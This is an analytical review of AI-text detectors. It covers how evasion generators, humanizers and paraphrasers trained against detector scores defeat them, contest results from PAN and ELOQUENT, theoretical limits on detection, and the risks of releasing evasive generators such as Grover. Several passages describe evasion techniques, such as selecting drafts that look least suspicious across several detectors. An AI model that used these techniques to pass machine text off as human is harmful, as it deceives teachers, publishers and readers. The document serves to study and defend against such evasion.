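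Even if a detector forgets nothing, it may learn to catch one version of a trick and miss the next. The Go-playing program KataGo has had this problem for years. Researchers trained an attacker that beat it by luring it into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from positions of this kind. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo gradually became immune to the original attacker, but the attacker, after further training, won again with a variation on the same trick.

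*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes two more rounds. A new attacker won 65% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 version. KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training data, but another new attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched much more deeply before each move. Retraining made the attacks harder, since later attackers needed more computation for the same gain or won less often. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and KataGo can play as many practice games as its computers allow. A detector's developer has to find valid evasions and texts reliably known to be human-written, so progress may well be slower.

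### Machine-written text among the human examples

Retraining requires recent human texts, but developers can't always tell which recent texts are human, so they often use another detector to label them. *IdeaLens* (2026) trained its detector on web documents from 2024 to 2026 that Pangram had labelled human, though some were probably machine-written.

The same difficulty affects testing. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 American news and opinion articles published on two days in November 2026. Pangram labelled 188 as AI and 812 as human, and the researchers compared other detectors' results with those labels. Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 1.8% of the articles labelled human, or about 15. These all count as false positives in the test, but some may be machine-written articles that Pangram missed.

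A machine-written text that gets past Pangram may later enter another detector's training data as an example of human writing. A few such texts can also shift the detector's threshold if they are in the data used to set it. Suppose a developer sets the threshold for a false positive rate of 1% using 1,000 supposedly human texts, 30 of which are machine-written. If the detector ranks every machine-written text above every human one, those 30 get the highest scores. Only ten texts can score above the threshold, so the other 20 fall below it, and the detector will miss about two-thirds of similar machine-written texts.

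Simple mistakes can have the same effect. Shill found machine-written text in 336 of the 1,008 "human" records in one of DetectRL's prepared test sets, and in 10,847 of the 32,574 in the matching training set. The original collection was sound, so the error must have occurred when someone split it. Duan and colleagues also used DetectRL, but their test sample was probably less affected, because Binoculars matched about 89% of its labels. If a third of the human texts had been machine-written, even a perfect detector would have matched only about 83%.

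In September 2026, TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* reported on a study by Fırat Mıhcı of rewritten machine text in scientific papers. Mıhcı is a computational linguist who founded the humanizer company HumanizeMy.ai and so has a commercial interest in the subject. TechRadar calls it an open study and names no journal. Mıhcı counted words associated with AI, such as "intricate" and "showcase", in 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026. After late 2022, their frequency rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words in computational linguistics and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience, but only from 0.9 to 1.3 in mathematics.

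Mıhcı argues that once an editor accepts rewritten machine text as human, "the disguise becomes part of the answer key". Detectors trained on older writing may then wrongly flag people who have picked up the new vocabulary, and those trained on newer papers may accept machine-written text as normal.

Other work supports the claim that language models have changed scientific writing. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) tracked 12 such words across six scholarly databases. A study in *Science Advances* estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts*.

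But word counts don't measure the feedback loop that Mıhcı describes. A good humanizer would remove the telltale words, so a word count would miss the texts most likely to pass as human. The share of abstracts containing "delve" fell from 2.75% in 2024 to 0.12% in the incomplete data for 2026. Humanizers could have caused this, but so could newer language models that use the word less, or authors who had learned to avoid it. To measure the loop, someone would have to train detectors on human texts from different years and compare how much machine-written text each one misses.

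Developers can avoid contamination by using only human texts from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. But if all the human texts are old and all the machine-written ones are new, the detector may learn to recognize the date instead of the author, much as Galat and Rizoiu's detector apparently came to treat old-fashioned prose as human. *Frontier models need only one text* describes a way to check for this by changing every year mentioned in each document to 2026 and counting how many verdicts change.

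## What the failures show about detectors

A detector that relies on a misleading cue, such as a text's date, can score almost perfectly until it is tested on a different kind of text. Its errors are therefore good evidence of which cues it uses. A large public collection of such errors comes from two linked contests, in which some teams build detectors and others try to fool them.

### Builders against breakers

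PAN, a workshop series on identifying authors by their style, runs the contest for detectors, while ELOQUENT, which evaluates the output of language models, runs the one for evaders. ELOQUENT's organizers choose human texts and have ChatGPT summarize them. The evading teams get only the summaries and have their models write new texts of about 500 words from them. PAN's detectors then try to tell the new texts from the human originals.

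In 2024, the first year, the detectors won easily. Each received a pair of texts and had to pick the human one. This task needs no threshold, because a detector that scores every text too high is still right if it scores the machine-written text higher. Bevendorff and colleagues tested 43 detectors on 70 sets of texts, and the best scored 0.924 out of 1. Unexpected languages and very short texts caused the most trouble, and none of the three evading teams consistently fooled the better detectors. But many of the detectors were poor, and a program that only compared the lengths of the two texts ranked above 10 of the 30 entries.

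In 2025 the detectors received one text at a time, so each needed a threshold. The winner, by Macko, Moro and Srba, averaged 0.989 across five measures. It missed 1.8% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 0.6% of human ones. The runner-up scored 0.929, barely more than the 0.922 of a simple program that counts short word sequences. Bevendorff and colleagues credit the winner's success partly to its developers testing each version on 2,000 texts from 18 other collections and keeping the one that did best there rather than on the contest's own data.

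The evaders had improved too. The most successful set of texts scored 0.63, so the average detector misjudged about 63% of them. Galat and Rizoiu put the best result for 2024 at 0.049 and attribute the jump to better instructions and editing, since the evaders could have used the same language models a year earlier. The switch from pairs to single texts may also have helped. The 0.63 is an average over all the detectors, so it is consistent with the winner's 0.989. Most detectors scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on the evaders' texts, while the winner did much better.

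On average, the detectors also wrongly flagged 15% of the 22 human originals. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute this entirely to two texts, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and a 2025 introduction to language models, but two texts out of 22 could produce a false positive rate of at most 9%, and one detector in the contest flagged every human text it received. Flagging the treaty is an understandable mistake, since its language is formulaic and many websites reproduce it, which probably makes it very predictable to a language model.

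### The 2026 results

For 2026, the organizers made the machine-written texts harder to recognize. According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), they told language models to imitate a particular human author and planned to include new models and unknown methods of disguising text in the test. But they used the same genres as in the training data, so the contest provides little evidence of how detectors handle unfamiliar genres.

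Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, gives the final ranking, from which these are selected results.

| Detector | Overall score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.975 | 0.989 |
| Thorat's entry (second) | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| Winner of 2025, entered for comparison | 0.968 | 0.995 |
| Fourth place | 0.921 | 0.981 |
| Seventh place | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| Program that flags every text | 0.728 | 0.500 |

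About three-quarters of the test texts were machine-written, so a program that flags everything scores as high as 0.728. Only two new detectors beat the 2025 winner, by less than 0.01, and both had a slightly lower AUROC.

Thorat's other results distinguish poor ranking from a badly set threshold, two failures that look alike in an overall score. One of his detectors had an AUROC of 0.982 on the ELOQUENT test, so it ranked nearly all the machine-written texts above the human ones. Yet it judged only 77% of the texts correctly, because the contest's threshold of 0.5 was too high for its scores. Its other scores imply that almost all its flags were right but that it missed about 24% of the machine-written texts. A second detector had a lower AUROC, 0.927, but judged 87% correctly.

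A developer can fix a bad threshold without retraining the detector, but only with texts like those the detector will be used on. Thorat adjusted the second detector's scores using about 26,000 texts from 13 collections. The adjustment raised the detector's overall score from 0.960 to 0.974 on PAN's main test and lowered it from 0.920 to 0.911 on the ELOQUENT test.

Galat and Rizoiu won the 2026 contest for evaders with a score of 0.144, where lower is better. The worst of the ten leading entries scored 0.926. In 2025 higher scores were better, so the two years' scores aren't comparable. For each topic, Galat and Rizoiu generated many texts and tested them on eight detectors of different kinds. They judged each text by its most suspicious result from any detector, then submitted the text for which that result was least suspicious.

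Tommasel and Rodriguez trained their generators against a single stand-in, a smaller version of the 2025 winner, assuming the 2026 detectors would pick up similar patterns. Their two entries scored 0.320 and 0.338. Against the stand-in, the same two generators had evasion rates of 98.5% and 80.3%, so most of the difference between them disappeared in the contest. The generator that did better against the stand-in had apparently learned more about evading it without learning much more about evading detectors in general. The comparison with Galat and Rizoiu is less clear, because their winning texts came from Claude, a far more capable model than the small Llama model Tommasel and Rodriguez trained.

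The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a similar programme called GenAI. In its 2024 pilot, reported in June 2025, some teams entered generators that summarized sets of documents, and others entered detectors that tried to tell those summaries from human ones. The 2026 text challenge adds a third role, for prompters. If different teams supply the prompts and the models, the results could help show how much each contributes to evading detection. The PAN and ELOQUENT results can't show this because each evading team chose both its prompts and its model.

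### Why audits of commercial detectors disagree

Schools and publishers mostly use commercial detectors, and audits of these have reached very different conclusions. In August 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram largely withstood a humanizer. A year later, Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer to get nearly all their abstracts past Pangram. Both studies found Pangram very good at catching undisguised text, so their results conflict only on humanized text.

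A humanizer changes text in consistent ways that a detector's developer can learn. Pangram's staff collected samples from 19 humanizers and paraphrasers. A detector trained on a tool's output may catch nearly all of it, but may miss nearly all the output of a tool that the developer has never seen or that has changed since training. Detection rates for a single tool therefore tend to be very high or very low, and an audit can report either, depending on which tool the auditor picked.

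Suppose a detector misses 1% of the output of 19 humanizers and 96% of the output of a twentieth. An auditor who tests one tool at random has a 95% chance of finding the detector robust. An auditor who tests all 20 and averages the results finds a miss rate of about 6%. An evader who can try all 20 will use the twentieth and succeed 96% of the time.

A generator trained on the detector's score can also find weaknesses that no existing tool exploits. Such a test measures whether the detector has a weakness this generator can reach, not how well it handles the disguises people actually use. A person can also search by hand, which is how the journalist at Indicator found Pangram's weak spots.

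Neither kind of test replaces the other. A school whose students use popular humanizers learns most from an audit of those tools, repeated whenever the tools or the detector change. A platform that expects a well-funded propaganda campaign needs to know what a search aimed at its own detector would find. A fixed tool can also evade a detector better than a generator trained against a different one. The generator that David and Gervais trained against OpenAI's classifier, for example, got nothing past Originality.ai.

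### A ceiling on every detector

All these are failures of particular detectors. In *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked how well the best possible detector could do. Their answer depends on how much machine-written text differs from human text, measured by the total variation distance (TV).

For any set of texts, such as all those that contain a semicolon, we can compare the share of machine-written text that falls in the set with the share of human text that does. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between these shares for any set. It is 0 if language models write every text exactly as often as people do, and 1 if no text could come from both.

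The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The share of machine-written text in it is the TPR and the share of human text is the FPR, so at every threshold

TPR − FPR ≤ TV.

The TPR can therefore never exceed FPR + TV, and of course it can't exceed 1 either. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the TPR against the FPR. Adding up the highest TPR allowed at each FPR gives

AUROC ≤ ∫ (x + TV) dx from 0 to 1 − TV, plus TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

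The integral covers the part of the curve where FPR + TV is below 1. The final TV term is the area under the rest of the curve, where the TPR can reach 1. The same inequality limits how much a detector can catch at a strict threshold.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

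If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine-written essays is 0.2, a school that accepts a 1% false positive rate can catch at most about a fifth of the machine-written ones, whatever detector it uses. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV will fall as language models write more like people, and that paraphrasing can lower it further. At a TV of 0, the best detector does no better than a coin toss, and the same is true of the discriminator in a generative adversarial network whose generator has succeeded perfectly.

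A detector's results can put a lower limit on TV, which the bound alone doesn't determine. TPR − FPR can't exceed TV, so if a detector works well, the two kinds of text must differ. The 2025 PAN winner had an average TPR of 98.2% and an FPR of 0.6%, which puts TV at about 0.98 or more for a typical collection in that contest. The other 23 detectors were therefore held back by something other than the theoretical ceiling.

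The same reasoning applies to some texts that evade detection. Ranganath and Ramesh's paraphrases lowered the AUROC of Binoculars to 0.06. Reversing the detector's scores would raise it to 0.94, which by the formula requires a TV of at least 0.65. The paraphrases therefore evaded Binoculars even though they were still very different from human writing. A better detector could fix this kind of failure.

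However, TV counts every difference between two collections, not only differences in authorship. If the human texts in a test are mostly about cooking and the machine-written ones about law, a detector can separate them by subject, and TV will be close to 1. TV also depends on whose writing is in the human collection. Machine-written text may be easy to tell from the average person's prose but hard to tell from a treaty or a non-native speaker's essay.

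### What more text can add

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit on a detector's performance rises when it sees more text. Slight differences between human and AI text add up over many passages, just as a slightly biased coin becomes easy to identify after enough tosses.

In a made-up example, 60% of machine-written passages contain a certain phrase, compared with 40% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance between machine and human text is 0.2 for a single passage. The detector counts how many passages from the same source contain the phrase.

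| Passages | AUROC | TPR at an FPR of no more than 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.93 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.998 | 96% |

The AUROC is only 0.60 with one passage, but the detector works well with 100, even though no single passage is any easier to classify. In general, the overlap between the two kinds of text shrinks roughly exponentially as the number of samples grows. The number of samples needed to reach a given AUROC rises with 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples the amount of text the detector needs.

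A generator can exploit that by using the phrase less often. If it used the phrase in 42% of passages instead of 60%, TV would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and the detector would need about 100 times as many passages. A student hands in only one essay, so a detector of student essays has little text to work with. A detector of automated social media accounts is in a better position, since it may have months of posts from each account.

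The example also assumes that each passage is an independent draw. Suppose instead that 40% of people always use the phrase and the others never do. A hundred passages by one person would then be no more informative than one. Real writing falls between these cases, because people have habits. A longer excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty would still read like a treaty, and a detector that mistook the short excerpt for machine writing would probably misclassify the longer one with more confidence. Chakraborty and colleagues also analyze samples that depend on each other, and find that the detector needs more of them.

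The two results are compatible because one limits how well any detector can perform at a given TV, while the other shows how additional text can raise TV. Neither establishes how large TV is for the best current models when somebody is trying to evade detection, or how far a generator can lower it before the text stops being useful. They also don't guarantee that a developer can build the best possible detector, which would have to know how likely a person and a machine each are to produce any given text. Retraining a detector offers some practical evidence of whether human and machine texts still differ. If the retrained detector can separate new evasions of the same kind from comparable human texts, the texts still differed and the old detector missed the difference. If it can't, the texts may really overlap, but the detector may also be too simple or have too few examples.

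A watermark avoids the problem by deliberately adding a difference. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) cited the limits of detection when they announced a new watermarking contest in *Overview of PAN 2026*. Teams hide a watermark in existing texts, the organizers alter the texts in undisclosed ways, and the teams' programs then look for the watermark. But a watermark works only if whoever produces the text adds one, and *Adversarial Paraphrasing* showed that guided paraphrasing can remove much of it.

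### The cues that detectors learn

If today's failures mostly come from the detectors and not from a theoretical limit, what the detectors have learned matters. Thorat trained five copies of a very small language model, each on a sample from a different collection of human and machine-written text, and tested each copy on all five collections. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Trained on | DACTYL | DetectRL | LLMTrace | MAGA-Bench | Personagen |
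|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACTYL | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| DetectRL | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| LLMTrace | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MAGA-Bench | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Personagen | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The copy trained on DetectRL is nearly perfect on DetectRL but not much better than guessing on MAGA-Bench, so it must have relied largely on cues specific to its own collection. Personagen, the clearest case, contains only machine-written texts, so Thorat added human posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Every copy separates the human posts from the machine-written texts almost perfectly, probably because they come from such different sources. But the copy trained on this mixture does worse than any other on DACTYL. Larger detectors may learn better cues, but a tiny model's high score on a collection suggests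 that the collection contains easy cues.

Thorat's remedy was to filter the training data. The five small models voted on each text, and he discarded it if fewer than three voted to keep it or if more than one was confidently wrong about it. This removed 12 to 17% of the texts in the three collections he used, and the detectors he trained on the rest did well in the contest. But the filter discards machine-written texts that several classifiers confidently label as human, which are the texts a probing generator searches for. It may therefore remove the examples that would train a detector to resist evasion.

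*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid misleading cues. In a related contest, the team had found that cues tied to particular language models separated the training texts well but never occurred in texts from a new subject area. For PAN they therefore used only 44 general measures, such as the variety of a text's vocabulary. These can be calculated for any text but don't necessarily distinguish human writing from machine writing. The entry came seventh, with an AUROC of 0.891, well behind detectors that learned their own cues from large collections of text.

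Results from the 2025 contest also suggest that the cues detectors respond to are features of a recognizable machine style, which a model can partly drop when told to. The detectors still recognized texts as human when volunteers had tried to hide their personal style, but they missed more machine-written texts when language models were told to mask theirs. Bevendorff and colleagues point out, however, that the volunteers weren't trying to write like a machine, and that some of the machine-written texts had other disguises as well.

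Shared cues also explain why some evasions transfer. A text that lacks a cue evades detectors that rely on it, but a detector that relies on a different cue may still catch it. This fits the earlier results, in which an evasion usually carried over to detectors with a similar mechanism or similar training data. Many successful evasions still fail against some detectors, so they haven't become indistinguishable from human writing. RADAR (text, 2023), for example, caught nearly all the paraphrases that Binoculars had almost entirely missed.

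Galat and Rizoiu found the same split in experiments with the evasion method that won the 2025 contest. Compared with undisguised text, the method raised the fool rate of a classifier trained on the contest's data by 0.54 to 0.91, depending on which language model wrote the texts. It raised the fool rate of Binoculars, which was not trained on that data, by at most 0.10.

### How an average hides a blind region

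That classifier had an AUROC of 0.9994 on the contest's validation texts, yet it misclassified disguised texts by Claude almost every time. These results are compatible because the validation set contained few or no texts like the disguised ones. In the 2025 contest, the three most effective disguises worked even better against the ten best detectors than against the whole field. Bevendorff and colleagues take this as a sign that the leading detectors had adapted too closely to the training data.

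Adding the missing kind of text to a test may not reveal the weakness. If that text makes up 1% of the machine-written texts, a detector that misses all of it loses one percentage point of its TPR, which could easily be mistaken for noise. An evader who finds the same weakness can write every text that way. The retrained detector that flagged modern prose but passed most of Claude's old-fashioned prose had this kind of weakness.

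A tester can make such regions easier to see by reporting results for each kind of text separately, with the worst result next to the average. Bevendorff and colleagues do this for the 2025 contest. The winner's scores were very consistent across the test collections, and its weakness against DIPPER's rewrites appeared only when the researchers sorted the texts by disguise instead of by source. A breakdown can reveal weaknesses only in the categories that the tester thought to separate, but a probing generator can find weaknesses in others.

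## The risk that the generator is used to deceive

A probing generator that finds an unsuspected weakness is just as useful to someone who wants to exploit that weakness. A tester and a cheat want the same output, which is text that the detector passes and that still serves its purpose. They differ only in whether they give it to the detector's developer or to a teacher. Improvements such as a constraint on meaning or a reward that combines two detectors therefore also make the generator more useful for deception.

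Restricting access to the detector protects it only while the generator is being trained. After training, Ranganath and Ramesh's paraphraser works without a detector, so anyone with a copy can run it privately, and the detector's owner sees only the finished text.

### Five things that can leak

A project can disclose its idea, its code, its trained model, its evasive samples or a list of the detector's weaknesses. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that a publication makes the most difference to people who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. A new idea helps groups skilled enough to write the code themselves. Code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps people who can't pay for training. The last two rows of the table extend this reasoning to samples and weaknesses.

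| What becomes public | Whom it helps to deceive | What a detector's developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | Skilled groups that had not thought of it | A warning, and a plan for building a test version |
| The code | People who can run a training program but not write one | A quicker route to the same test |
| The trained model | People without the money or skill to train one | As many training samples as needed |
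| Evasive samples | People who can train an imitation on them | Training samples, but only a fixed set |
| A list of weaknesses | Anyone who can instruct a chatbot | Knowledge of what to repair |

A list of a detector's weaknesses takes the least skill to exploit. Someone who reads that the detector misses essays written in the style of 1910 can ask a chatbot for one. Samples of text that evaded the detector are safer to release, but Pedrotti and colleagues' generator learned to evade detectors from examples alone, so a large collection of samples might be enough to train another generator.

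### Grover and the case for releasing the generator

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) make the best-known argument for publishing a generator of deceptive text. To study machine-written propaganda before it became common, they trained a language model called Grover on 120 gigabytes of news. Given a headline, a date and the name of an outlet, Grover writes a matching article.

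Readers found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. Zellers and colleagues gave Grover the headlines and other details of human-written propaganda articles and had it write new versions. The average trustworthiness rating rose from 2.19 to 2.42 on a scale that ends at 3. Readers rated Grover's ordinary news below the human originals.

The researchers then turned Grover into a detector by training it on 5,000 articles it had generated and 5,000 written by people. They reported that it classified 92% of new articles correctly, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. They concluded that the best defense against Grover was Grover itself, and that researchers should therefore release strong generators. The table gives their detailed results as the percentage of articles classified correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

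| Detector | Detector's parameters | Grover with 1.5 billion parameters | Grover with 355 million | Grover with 124 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0 | 78.9 | 93.7 |
| Grover | 124 million | 71.3 | 79.4 | 90.0 |

Much of Grover's lead comes from its size. The detector that scored 92% has over four times as many parameters as its largest rivals. On text from the largest generator, the middle-sized Grover beat models of similar size by only 9 to 12 points.

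The table also weakens the case for release. Zellers and colleagues write that Grover detects false news well even when the generator is much larger, but the smallest detector was right only 71% of the time against the largest generator. A propagandist with enough money could train a bigger generator than any the defenders have. The researchers estimate that training the largest Grover cost $25,000 and collecting its data another $10,000.

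Another experiment with Grover gives better support for releasing the generator. When the detector had only a few articles from the largest Grover to learn from, its accuracy stayed around 50%. Adding articles from a smaller Grover raised it to about 78%. A defender who has a weaker version of the attacker's generator can therefore detect its articles much more accurately than one who has no version at all.

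The team published the code and the smaller models in 2019 and gave the largest model to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers justifies the release by arguing that Grover could do little damage, because its articles were easy to detect and a propagandist would still need a lot of human labor to direct it. Zellers also argues that others could easily build something similar, and that researchers needed the model itself because a restricted demonstration would either fail to prevent misuse or hinder work on defenses. That September the team released the largest model publicly, partly because other groups had since released large language models.

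These reasons apply poorly to a generator trained to evade detection. Grover had not learned to avoid detectors, and it could recognize the articles it wrote. A paraphraser trained on a detector's score doesn't come with a matching detector, and if the training worked, its output isn't easy to detect.

Releasing Grover also gave attackers a detector to practice on. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when the Grover team discarded the articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them. They see this as a reason not to make a detector freely available.

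### What later tests did to the claim

Pu, Sarwar and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake Text Detection*, tested Grover's detector on news articles they bought from two commercial services, AI-Writer and ArticleForge, and compared its results with those of five other detectors. Two of these, RoBERTa-Defense and FAST, had also been trained on Grover's articles. The table gives F1 scores for machine-written text.

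| Detector | Original test | AI-Writer | ArticleForge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 87.1 | 87.6 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa-Defense | 86.3 | 92.1 | 87.4 |
| FAST | 87.0 | 94.9 | 88.5 |

RoBERTa-Defense did better than Grover on both services' articles with less than a tenth of the parameters, so the generator itself was not the best defense. Pu and colleagues also note that Grover's high accuracy on its own text was measured in an unrealistic situation, because a defender seldom has the attacker's generator.

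However, the two better detectors had trained on Grover's output. The other three, which had trained on more general text from GPT-2, mostly did much worse on the same news, with F1 scores as low as 1.6. The comparison can't separate the benefit of training on Grover's articles from that of training on news. Still, it suggests that defenders gained more from training on Grover's articles than from using Grover as the detector. A team can share such articles without sharing the model.

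Even a perfect version of Grover's detector would establish only that a machine wrote an article. Schuster and colleagues showed that knowing this isn't enough to tell whether the article is false. The defense therefore becomes less useful as honest newsrooms use language models more.

### What recent projects released

Ranganath and Ramesh published both their code and their trained paraphraser. They describe the paraphraser as a tool for testing robustness, not a production evasion system, and argue that openness about attacks will push developers to build sturdier detectors. But the model works equally well for someone who wants to evade detection, and they didn't develop or test a defense. Zellers had called for norms that discourage releasing attacks before there are defenses against them, and this release doesn't meet that standard. The model's main practical limit is that many of its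 paraphrases seem to lose part of the original meaning.

Galat and Rizoiu released their detectors along with their attack prompts, so that developers can train against the attack before the next contest. They also reported that adding old books to the training data had failed, so that others would not rely on it. Their release helps defenders more, but it is also easier for an attacker to use, because the method needs only prompts and a capable chatbot, and an evader can check drafts against the published detectors before submitting them.

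David and Gervais argue that evasion protects authors, because detectors threaten the privacy and freedom of people who write with AI assistance and may flag their work unfairly. False accusations are a real problem, as the results for non-native English speakers show. But David and Gervais's system rewrites text with a language model, so someone who wrote an essay unaided would end up handing in a machine-written one. The system mainly helps people hide that they used AI. David and Gervais also recommend disclosing AI assistance where it matters, and a writer who does that doesn't need the tool.

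Ma and colleagues acknowledge that others could use the methods in RADAR (news, 2026) to write more deceptive false news. They present the generator strictly as a means of training detectors, and they encourage rate limits, logging and human review whenever testers use it. These safeguards only work if someone runs the generator as a service and monitors it, so they don't restrict a copy on another person's computer. The system's written feedback is also sensitive, because it explains which details exposed a false story and suggests how to revise it.

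### When publication helps defenders more

Supporters of openness argue that determined attackers will evade detectors whether or not generators are published. Training an evasive generator is cheap. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for each processor, one of David and Gervais's models would cost about $50 to train, compared with $25,000 for the largest Grover model. Openness also benefits the people who rely on detectors. A school can't decide how much weight to give a detector's flag unless somebody publishes the detector's failures, and a company that tests its own product has little incentive to publish them.

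Shevlane and Dafoe accept that some attackers would find the method themselves, but they object to judging a release only by the most capable attackers, because many wrongdoers lack the researchers a state may have. A large platform may also learn little from the publication, since it employs many AI researchers and could often discover the weakness without help. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another team would soon publish the same thing, and they advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

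Much of the case for openness comes from computer security, where researchers routinely publish flaws in software after warning the maker. This works because the maker can usually write a complete fix within weeks and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI is often harder to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits, such as recognizing colleagues by their voices. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only security, not the other benefits of open science.

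Detectors fall somewhere between these cases. A company that runs its detector online can update it for all customers at once, much like software. Nobody can do that for copies of an open detector that people have downloaded. A retrained detector may also still miss a small variation on the attack.

A simple inequality shows what has to happen for publication to reduce deception. Let N be the number of disguised texts that people submit each month and m the share of them that detectors miss. Publication leaves fewer successful evasions only if

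N_after × m_after < N_before × m_before.

Suppose a few skilled people submit 1,000 disguised essays a month, and detectors miss 90% of them, or 900. A research team then publishes an easy-to-use generator, and people start submitting 20,000 disguised essays a month. Until the developers retrain their detectors, 18,000 essays a month get through. If retraining cuts the miss rate to 5%, 1,000 still get through, slightly more than before the release. At a miss rate of 2%, the number falls to 400, and publication has helped. But if a quarter of the essays go to schools that still use the old detector, 4,800 get through even when the retrained detector misses only 2% of the rest.

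These numbers are invented, and some cheats would give up once the detectors improved. But the example shows why the trained model is the riskiest thing to release. It raises N the most, while the developers might lower m by a similar amount with samples alone.

Detectors seem to improve slowly in practice. In 2025, David and Gervais chose two open detectors for their popularity, measured by monthly downloads, and one was OpenAI's classifier from 2019. The method that won the ELOQUENT contest in 2025 was public well before the 2026 contest, and Galat and Rizoiu found that retraining a detector on its output almost completely stops it. Yet an entry apparently named after that method came third in 2026, with a score of 0.197 against the winner's 0.144, so many of the contest's detectors had evidently not been retrained this way.

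### Evidence of actual use

Companies openly sell humanizers, but the studies that tested them don't show how many people use them or why. Some customers want to cheat, and others may fear a false accusation. A student who can already buy a humanizer gains little from a published research model except a lower price and more privacy.

Businesses were selling machine-written articles before most of these humanizers existed. In 2020 and 2021, Pu and colleagues collected 3,000 articles from three services aimed at people who want their websites to rank higher in search results. One charged $57 for a month of unlimited articles. They also collected comments by a GPT-3 bot that talked with Reddit users for about a week before the users realized what it was. The services said they used customized language models, but nothing in the study suggests they had trained those models to evade detectors.

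Shevlane and Dafoe describe a fraud in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The victims trusted the familiar voice, so the criminals had to fool a person rather than a detector.

OpenAI looked for signs of misuse while it was releasing GPT-2. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report that they monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found discussions of misuse, including a few explicit plans, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Most participants seemed to lack the skill to go further. The researchers also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, and acknowledged that public forums reveal little about what states or sophisticated criminals do.

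None of these cases has a known link to a published research generator that evades detectors, but this is only weak reassurance. The fraud and the forum monitoring predate 2023, when researchers began training language models against detectors of machine-written text. Rewritten text also doesn't show which tool produced it, and detectors don't flag successful evasions.

### Safeguards for a release

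A team can choose to give a model only to people it has vetted. Zellers found this unsatisfactory for Grover because checking every applicant took a lot of time and his team had made up the rules by itself. OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with four research organizations after extensive negotiations over legal agreements. Vetting fails once a single copy gets out, and it doesn't stop others from building their own version from the published idea. Two master's students did this with GPT-2 and released the result, partly to show that it was possible. But most people who want to deceive can't build their own version, so vetting can still keep the number of users down.

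Delaying release gives defenders time to prepare. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps in 2019, from the smallest version in February to the largest in November. It studied misuse during that time and found little of it. For an evasive generator, the most useful delay would follow the practice in computer security, where researchers would send their evasions to the makers of the affected detectors and publish after a fixed period. Retraining works well against a generator that doesn't change, so the miss rate could fall before the number of the generator's users rises, though not for detectors that nobody maintains.

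Teams can also share samples and keep the model private. In May 2019 OpenAI published texts by all four versions of GPT-2 while it was still withholding the two largest. Pu and colleagues' results suggest that even a few samples can improve a detector considerably. One detector's F1 score on ArticleForge's articles rose from 19.7 to 85.3 after further training on 10 of those articles and 10 human ones, and to 93.7 with 100 of each. The articles came from an ordinary commercial service, so samples from a generator trained for evasion might help less. Researchers also can't tell from a fixed collection what the generator would do on a new subject or after more training.

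Limits on queries make it harder to train a generator against a commercial detector, but they didn't stop David and Gervais. Some methods need only a few thousand queries, which an attacker could spread over many accounts. Limits work best against a search that queries the detector thousands of times for each essay. They can't stop a generator that has finished training or that learned from an open detector. Pu and colleagues developed an attack that needs no detector, because it uses a public language model to choose which words to replace.

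A detector can also keep its score secret and return only a label, "human" or "machine". This removes the information about near misses that makes training efficient, but REACT's attacker avoids this problem by using a stand-in detector. Hiding the score also hurts honest users, because a teacher can no longer tell a borderline case from a confident one.

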